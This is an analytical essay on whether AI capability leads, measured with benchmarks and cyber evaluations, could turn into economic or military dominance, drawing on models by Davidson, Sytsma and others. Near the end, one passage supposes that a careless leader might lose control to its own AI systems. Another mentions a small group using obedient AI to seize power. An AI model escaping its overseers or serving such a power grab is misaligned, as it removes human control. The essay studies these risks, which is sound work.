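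Companies can also stop releasing open models. Epoch AI describes Meta and Alibaba as leaning towards closed releases in early 2026, though DeepSeek's success with R1 had earlier pushed several Chinese companies towards open ones.

### The falling cost of a known level

A follower can also catch up just by waiting, because better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of the same quality. By Abiri's figures, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70 percent a year.

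*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this fall. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford to reach any given level of capability. The *performance effect* is that each actor can reach a higher level with the money it already spends, so those who spend most can also move the frontier forward.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower spends $100 million, and the cost of reaching any given capability level falls by 70 percent a year. After a year, the follower's $100 million buys what $333 million bought before, and the leader's $1 billion buys what $3.33 billion bought before. The follower is closer to the leader's original level, but the leader still has ten times as much *effective compute*, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently it is used. The follower reaches the leader's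 original level after about 23 months. If both also triple their budgets every year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower reaches that level in 12 months, but the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

Which effect matters more depends on what the capability is for. Someone who wants to break into a badly defended hospital network only needs a model that is good enough, and the access effect eventually provides one. An army that wants to beat another army's AI needs the better model, so the performance effect can keep it ahead even as its old models spread everywhere. But the performance effect is weak if ten times as much compute produces only a slightly better model.

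### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures lags with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. AISI presents its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
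|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
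| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is at the low end of what its data support. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples, even if it was probably worse. Requiring the open model to have a higher central score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI found on a later page that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress.

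CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. V4 Pro is about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of moving software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

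AISI tested hacking ability on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the longer network attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

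In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some commentators declared that the gap with US models had closed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* relays one such claim, from a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12.

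A week after the release, however, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When tested on turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because safeguards on the public versions of the American models would leave a copier with fewer examples of successful attacks.

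Leads between American companies are much shorter. Going by release dates and central scores in Epoch AI's tables, the top place on the index passed between OpenAI and Google DeepMind six times in the year to March 2026. In Epoch AI's record, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 took it. By Epoch AI's later scores, Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14. In the last few changes, the scores differed by only about one point, well within the margin of error, so the two companies were nearly tied. No Chinese company had taken the top place in Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China.

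### What the tests miss

Developers can tune their models to public tests, and followers appear to do so more. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compared public with private tests, found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Other errors can overstate the gap. Some hosting companies run open models badly, which lowers the models' scores, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested.

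Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because all these lags are measured between public releases. A forum comment from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the public gap at under two months by comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But the commenter added that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and thought this alone made the true gap about six months. The estimate is rough, but it is right to count unreleased models, because a company can use them to speed up its own research.

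Scores also don't measure how many copies a developer can run. Two countries with equally good models are still unequal if one can run a million copies and the other a hundred thousand. Cheaper models can offset part of this gap. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

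Models with similar scores may not be equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the excitement about it, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

### What a four-month lag is worth

The faster capability doubles, the larger the ratio between leader and follower that a given lag represents.

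| Doubling time | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 256 |

If capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's capability. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every month, but the lag stays at four months, the follower has a sixteenth. A short lag today is therefore weak evidence that leads will stay harmless.

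The lag might also shrink. If everything the follower does becomes four times faster too, it will be one month behind and again have half the leader's capability. But some delays may be hard to shorten, such as hiring people or getting chips. If a training run still took three months while capability doubled every month, the leader would move ahead by a factor of 8 during the run, even if the follower had known every detail from the start. Faster progress also gives the leader more reason to keep its discoveries private, as companies do in Kokotajlo's scenario, and that would cut off several of the channels at once.

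### Whether policy can preserve a lead

Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last, and that governments which drop safety rules to get ahead are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. His main evidence is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

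Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It attributes the current small gap to Chinese talent and two workarounds, distillation and access to restricted American chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote use in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when the paper appeared in May. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would gain from the policies it recommends.

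The two also disagree about *export controls*, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Abiri thinks they encourage Chinese firms to stockpile chips, make their own and use scarce ones more efficiently. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among affected firms. But the study measured research spending and patents at chip companies, which don't show what an AI laboratory could do with more chips. The leader can also benefit from efficiency gains made under scarcity once they become known. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

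The measured lags do not fit either account well. Abiri's converging scores come partly from tests that both sides had nearly mastered, where the gap has to shrink. The lag in time has not collapsed, since Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 and CAISI's estimate for April 2026 is eight months. But the measured lags do not show a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months either. The longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI found was 14 months, and the shortest was 4.

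The earlier cost example shows roughly what Anthropic's target would require. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 12-month lead requires a tenfold advantage and a 24-month lead a hundredfold one. The United States already has about ten times China's compute, so copying and good engineering probably explain why China's lag is nearer eight months than twelve. If distillation triples China's effective compute, ending it completely would add about six months to the lag. If China's industry were limited to chips equal to 2 percent of Nvidia's output and could copy nothing, its fiftyfold disadvantage would put it about 20 months behind. Anthropic's range is possible on these assumptions, but only with much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

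The United States has stayed ahead for more than three years, but it has had each new capability to itself for only several months. Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits. Both he and Anthropic think the value of a lead depends on what its holder can do before a rival catches up.

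## Whether the leader's economy could outgrow everyone else's

A leader with better AI than anyone else for a few months or years could use that time to grow its economy. If its economy became many times larger than all others combined, it could outspend them on chips, factories and weapons without attacking anybody. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

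### Why automated labour could speed up growth

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When economies all grow at about the same steady rate, a large economy doesn't get larger relative to the others.

A country can turn some of its output into new machines but not into new workers, and machines are of little use without people to run them. AGI combined with capable robots would remove this limit, because the country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output.

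This loop makes growth faster, but growth keeps accelerating only if technology improves too. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 30 percent of its output, each dollar of machines and robots produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 10 percent a year. If better technology doubles that output to a dollar, growth rises to 25 percent. A larger automated economy can also fund more research, so growth may become superexponential.

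When growth accelerates, a constant lag in years produces a growing ratio between two economies, as it does between two AI developers. Davidson's example is a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, the rival is 14 years behind. If output eventually doubles every two years and the lag is still 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead. Its economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and makes up over 99 percent of their combined output.

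Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason for doubt is that a few tasks might limit total output. Suppose AI does 90 percent of all work at almost no cost, but only people can do the remaining 10 percent. Once everyone has moved to those tasks, output can be at most ten times as high as before, and growth would then slow again.

Growth models may also overstate how fast the leader's economy could grow. In a conversation about the economics of AI published by Epoch AI, one speaker warned that a standard model, named after the economist Charles Jones, sets no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. In that model, a country that adds AI researchers fast enough can make technology improve at any speed. In practice, some experiments can't start until others have finished.

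### Why half of world output is the threshold

If every country grew only from its own resources, the largest would pull ahead of the rest. But countries that trade use each other's products and ideas, so a country's growth depends more on the size of its trading bloc than on its own size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could keep trading among themselves, and their bloc would be about three times its size.

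Suppose a bloc's growth rate is proportional to its output, and a bloc containing the whole world would start out growing at 4 percent a year. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, cuts off the rest of the world, it starts out growing at 1 percent and the rest of the world at 3 percent. After 30 years, the American share has fallen below 5 percent. If the United States starts with 60 percent instead, its share rises to 93 percent after 40 years. Under this assumption, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else by cutting them off.

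Davidson doubts that the United States could cross this threshold through clever trade deals. A country with a quarter of world output has a weak bargaining position because its share would shrink if it refused to trade. An obvious compromise is to split the gains so that everyone's share stays the same. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

He thinks a lead in AI could let one country's economy outgrow the rest of the world's, and compares this to industrial Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If the United States grew eightfold relative to everyone else, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and it would produce about 70 percent of world output. With the same relative growth, China, which produces about 20 percent of world output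 today, would reach two thirds.

The analogy to Britain is weak evidence because it rests on a single case, which took four centuries and ended with 92 percent of world output still elsewhere. Growing from 1 percent of world output to 8 percent is also much easier than outgrowing a world that already contains every other industrial economy. But the United States and China could each reach half of world output with a smaller relative gain than Britain's. The United States would need to triple its output relative to everyone else's, and China would need to quadruple it.

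A coalition could start from a better position. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. That is already past the threshold, but without Japan their share would fall to 46.5 percent.

### Supply chains and copying

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make those chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But a country with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover quickly. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate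 a deal that left it free to outgrow the others.

This assumes the damage is equal. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of world output, and a break cuts American output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to two thirds. The American share falls to 43 percent, so the rest of the world now produces more. The leader can credibly threaten a break only if it depends on the others less than they depend on it, or can replace what they supply within months.

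Davidson found copying a much stronger objection. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century because they could adopt existing methods. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its companies from selling many profitable products abroad. Each sale makes the seller and the buyer richer, but the buyer's country also learns something from it, and the seller has no reason to take that into account.

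Trade could even put most of the new industry outside the leader's borders. AI can supply abundant thinking, but thinking is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labor, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in Germany to build robots in existing factories there. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German firms might keep most of the profit, and the German government could tax it.

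Kokotajlo's argument that leaks and spying happen at human speed applies here only if the followers lack good AI. A German company that can rent a leading American system, or a Chinese system a few months older, can use it to reverse-engineer and copy the new robot. If the leader keeps its best systems at home and followers have nothing close to them, copying a product might take longer than the product stays useful.

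Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block copying, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. Americans might refuse to make themselves and fellow democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. A small group that had seized power would have fewer scruples, and could use obedient AI systems to police trade. He thinks the most likely route is that the United States and its allies extend their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Enforcement of those controls has had gaps so far, which suggests that even this would be difficult.

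A winning coalition would also face the risk that some of its members would later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the winners together, and that a single country's government could forbid part of its economy from breaking away. He adds that AI could enforce binding commitments, and that some people will take the risk anyway. But a government can prevent a split only while it controls its territory and its AI systems, so this answer works less well if the danger comes from inside the government.

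### Seizing resources that nobody owns

An economy that outgrows all the others may still lose its lead if technology reaches a ceiling and the followers catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. He also mentions the high seas and patents.

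A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of these resources, especially if others saw that losing the race would leave them at its mercy. Its share of power would then stay the same. But claims made in proportion to output can preserve a temporary lead. Suppose the leader briefly has 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead, and takes 90 percent of the sun's available energy. Once the followers have equally good technology, they still have only a tenth of the energy, whereas they could have caught up if nobody had claimed any.

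A race to claim solar energy might also turn a short lead into a large permanent advantage. For example, two countries could send out identical robots that collect the energy and build copies of themselves, so that each fleet doubles every year. If one country starts three years earlier, it has eight times as many robots when the free space runs out, and so gets about 89 percent of the energy. With a head start of seven years, it gets over 99 percent. But this assumes that the second country respects the first one's claims and can't attack its equipment, so the leader may need military superiority as well as an early start.

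### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before a rival caught up.

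Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not simply buy it. Starting with $1 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would stretch the nine months to almost nine years. He later thought his calculation should start after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing machines that copy themselves. This makes the plan more plausible, but he still considers it unlikely.

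Unlike a country, a company can refuse sales that would help its rivals without having to restrain thousands of other firms. But the company would also need its government not to intervene.

### RAND's model of two competing economies

Davidson's argument depends heavily on how large an economy is when growth accelerates. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma instead asks when a short head start turns into dominance. A *decisive economic advantage* is a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's lead until the follower cannot contest it. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could convert this advantage into military or political control.

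His model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's methods are, including its AI. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more AI labour it has put to work. The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more computing capacity and supporting infrastructure it has for running AI. When investment is slow, the model also tracks Δκ, the gap in ordinary capital such as factories. All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

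The gap in income per person, Δy, is 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz). If the leader has technology 1.5 times as good as the follower's and 1.35 times as much effective labour, its income per person is at first about 1.6 times the follower's. The ratio rises to 2 as the leader builds factories to match.

Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

- Change in Δx = φ + λₓΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)
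- Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λ_zΔz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if any)
- Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λ_hΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. The other terms describe how each gap affects itself and the others. Sytsma has little or no evidence for several of them, so he tried wide ranges of values.

| Term | What it measures | Range tried |
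|---|---|---|
| λₓ | How fast the technology gap closes, or feeds itself if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the use of AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
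| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

This ρ is unrelated to the ρ in the dispute about compute and research labour. With a λₓ of −0.14, copying alone would close half of the technology gap in about five years. A positive λₓ means that the gap grows faster as it gets larger, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

### When the gap closes and when it grows

If hardware is plentiful and investment is fast, the gaps close only when λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ. The second condition compares copying and market saturation, which close the gaps, with a feedback loop between technology and deployment, which widens them. In that loop, better AI is used more, and wider use makes it better.

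Suppose λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the loop's strength is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the leader's advantage disappears. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the loop's strength is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the advantage grows even though the follower copies just as well as before. Sytsma calls this a *development flywheel*, and it requires no intelligence explosion.

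The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the blocs. With β and ρ at 0.3, the gaps eventually double about every seven years. At that rate, a leader that is 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment would be 2.25 times ahead in each after seven years, 5 times after 14 years, and 26 times after 21 years.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases by how fast investment responds and whether hardware is scarce.

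| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The loop between technology and deployment decides the outcome | Scarcity slows deployment, but the leader can spend its income on more hardware |
| **Slow investment** | The same condition applies, but the income gap takes longer to open | Income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce each other after delays |

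Scarce hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower. With fast investment, the gap closes only if λₓ + λ_h + μ is below zero and λₓ(λ_h + μ) is greater than βμ. Suppose λₓ and λ_h are both −0.2 and β is 0.9. If μ is 0.03, λₓ(λ_h + μ) is 0.034 and βμ is 0.027, so the gap closes. If μ is 0.1, they are 0.02 and 0.09, so the gap grows. Sytsma matches his range for μ to additional spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of output a year. The low end is close to today's worldwide spending on cloud computing, and the high end resembles wartime mobilisation.

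If the technology gap between the leader and the follower is growing, the income gap grows too, but slow investment delays it. With yearly depreciation of 10 percent, capital takes about ten years to close half the distance to its new level.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each lasting 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and used fast investment in half the runs and slow investment in the rest. He drew each remaining term independently, with every value in its range equally likely. He then counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years.

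| Head start | Gap closes, fast / slow investment | Gap reaches 100-fold, fast / slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but hadn't reached 100-fold, and the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. So although roughly 80 percent of all runs met Sytsma's mathematical condition for a decisive advantage, in many of them the leader would not look dominant at that point.

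The length of the head start mainly affected how large the gap became within 20 years, and hardly affected whether it eventually closed. This follows from how the model is built, because the head start sets only the initial gap, and the other terms determine whether it then grows or shrinks.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. In 80 of the others, the leader kept turning income into hardware. Only two depended on the development flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips or electricity. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title as the report, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

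These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of his runs had self-reinforcing technology from the start, and in the model every such run diverges. Of these roughly 2,500 runs, 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 percent (82 runs) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts all the other ranges but thinks technology has only a 10 percent chance of reinforcing itself in this way should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time instead of about half.

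The top of the range for λₓ is also questionable. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He assumed that half of that progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, and calculated that the technology gap would grow by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies λₓ by the gap, so a gap of 2 grows twice as fast as a gap of 1. Starting from a gap of 1, steady growth of 0.5 a year makes the leader's technology 33 times as good after five years. If growth is instead proportional to the gap, as in the model, the leader's technology becomes almost 200,000 times as good, ignoring the model's other terms.

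### What a follower can do about it

Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times its own. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and its building of hardware. Under *ecosystem containment*, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Sytsma tested each policy at three strengths.

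| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When technology reinforced itself, strong denial that failed still delayed the 100-fold gap, but only by 1.3 years on average. If the follower acted much earlier, strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of these runs. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, but his results support this mainly for self-reinforcing technology. In the other runs, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, and the difference between weak and strong denial was very large.

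The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because they were mild. Strong denial lowered λₓ by only 0.06 in runs where λₓ could be as high as 0.5, so the technology gap usually kept reinforcing itself. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chips might do much more.

Export controls work for the United States because it and its allies control machines and chips that China needs. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would likewise need to control a bottleneck, such as ASML's machines or an essential mineral, to impose full-stack denial. This is another reason for it to act early, before the leader learns to make the product itself.

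### How far to trust the two accounts

Davidson argues that, to dominate, the leader needs more than half of world output, accelerating growth and a way to stop others from copying it. Sytsma argues that feedback within the leader's economy has to be stronger than the forces that close gaps. He finds routes to dominance without an intelligence explosion, but they are slow and rare in his simulations. Davidson's main feedback loop doesn't strictly need a software intelligence explosion either, since it runs through factories and robots as well as research.

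Sytsma and Davidson also treat country size differently. Sytsma measures income per person, and his equations have no term for population, so a small country with a good enough head start could become dominant. But if the follower has four times as many people, a 100-fold gap in income per person is only a 25-fold gap in total output. In Davidson's argument, a small country would first have to grow to more than half of the world economy or find allies.

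Sytsma's main model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, which he admits is unusual in economics. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that dominance is still possible. But the results of his formula depend heavily on how well AI can replace people. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labour as humans do, and a country increases its AI labour by 10 percent. Its total effective labour rises by about 9 percent if AI is a perfect substitute, and by 7.5 percent if AI is a good substitute (an elasticity of substitution of 2). If AI and human labour mostly complement each other (an elasticity of 0.5), effective labour rises by only 1 percent, so a lead in deployment gives almost no advantage. Sytsma's appendix result therefore covers only cases in which AI replaces human work fairly easily, and sceptical economists dispute that it will.

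A model with only two blocs also leaves out third countries, which could sell chips to both sides, copy the leader or join the follower. If one bloc has half of world output and two others have 30 and 20 percent, neither smaller bloc could catch up alone, but their combined output equals the leader's. Sytsma also assumes that the rate of copying stays constant however wide the gap becomes. He notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would eventually stop growing in some of the cases where his model has it widen forever, though it would still be very large.

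He assumes that AI systems work reliably and that people stay in control of them, so in the model faster deployment always helps the leader. If hasty deployment made a loss of control more likely, a careful leader would slow down and give up part of its lead, while a careless one might build the largest economy and then lose it to its own AI systems.

The comparison still helps interpret the short lags between American and Chinese models. Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the capability gap but not the infrastructure gap. If the leader keeps spending its income on more hardware, its economy could still outgrow that of a country with similar models.

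### Whether AGI favours very large organisations

Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, and a merged firm can avoid adding a separate profit margin at each stage of production. Suppose one monopoly makes engines, another uses them to make trucks, and production otherwise costs nothing. At a price of P, buyers want 12 − P trucks. If each firm adds its own profit margin, the price is 9 and they sell 3 trucks. If they merge, the most profitable price is 6 and they sell 6 trucks. Buyers pay less per truck, and total profit rises from 27 to 36.

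Firms stop growing because people are hard to coordinate. Employees have their own aims, managers hide bad news, and the cost of monitoring everyone rises faster than the number of staff. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AGI could remove most of these costs. If every worker were a copy of one system loyal to the chief executive, the workers would have no private aims and could tell each other the truth. Companies could then grow far larger than they are today. Dai saw no efficiency reason why one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy, and expected that some countries might put all their productive resources under a single system to outcompete the rest. Bostrom had similarly argued that an AI made of loyal parts could keep secrets more easily, because it has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

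Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for AGI that reliably follows one person's intentions, but raised doubts. Even loyal workers may find it hard to share complicated plans. Laws already stop monopolies from merging, so he worried more about governments than companies. He also questioned whether efficiency decides which countries survive, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear as a bankrupt firm does.

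Dai replied that less efficient countries would have a shrinking share of resources and bargaining power, and that military rivalry would push them to centralise too. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to do better, though he admitted that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory. He also quoted Carl Shulman on organisations made up of loyal software copies of human brains. Shulman thought that if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed such organisations could quickly overtake countries that banned them and gain most of the world's economic and military power.

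Greater economies of scale don't by themselves favour one country over another. If two countries have equally good AGI and centralising raises output by half, both can do it, and the ratio between their outputs stays the same. The leader gains only if it has something its rival lacks, such as an AI system reliable enough to run an economy a year before the rival has one. It would then have a year of higher output to spend on chips, and by Sytsma's equations, heavy enough spending could start a lasting divergence. The same could happen if one country refused for political reasons to put its economy under a single system and the other didn't. But the country that centralised would also risk a small group seizing its whole economy.

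## When better technology wins conflicts

A country with a larger economy and better AI has power over others only if it can win when they resist. The same advantage might let it win nearly every time or only slightly more than half the time, depending on the kind of conflict. Economists and military analysts have formulas that relate strength to victory, but the results depend heavily on what each formula assumes about luck, hiding places and force size.

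### How an edge becomes a chance of winning

In the *ratio form* of the contest success function, a side with strength x beats a rival with strength y with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where m is the decisiveness. The odds of winning are therefore the ratio of the two strengths, raised to the power m. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called m the "mass effect parameter", and he used the name "decisiveness parameter" in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). He pointed out that p can also stand for the share of a prize that each side takes, which suits a struggle over markets or territory better than a war to the finish.

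| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 10% edge | Chance with twice the strength | Strength ratio needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 361 |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 19 |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | 1.34 |
| 30 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1.10 |

When decisiveness (m) is 1, a 10 percent edge in strength barely improves the leader's odds, and a leader who wants to be 95 percent sure of winning needs 19 times its rival's strength. When m is 30, a 10 percent edge is enough to be that sure. Nobody knows what m would be in a war between two countries with advanced AI, because no such war has happened.

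A small edge matters more when a war consists of many separate fights. Suppose the side with the 10 percent edge has a 52.4 percent chance of winning each fight, and whoever wins most of the fights wins the war. The stronger side then wins the war about 68 percent of the time if there are 101 fights and about 93 percent of the time if there are 1,001, because luck averages out. It could therefore win a war of a thousand drone duels much more reliably than a single battle, unless a shared cause, such as a storm or a flaw in one side's software, decides all the duels together.

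Hirshleifer also proposed a *difference form*, in which the chance of winning depends on how many more units of strength one side has:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

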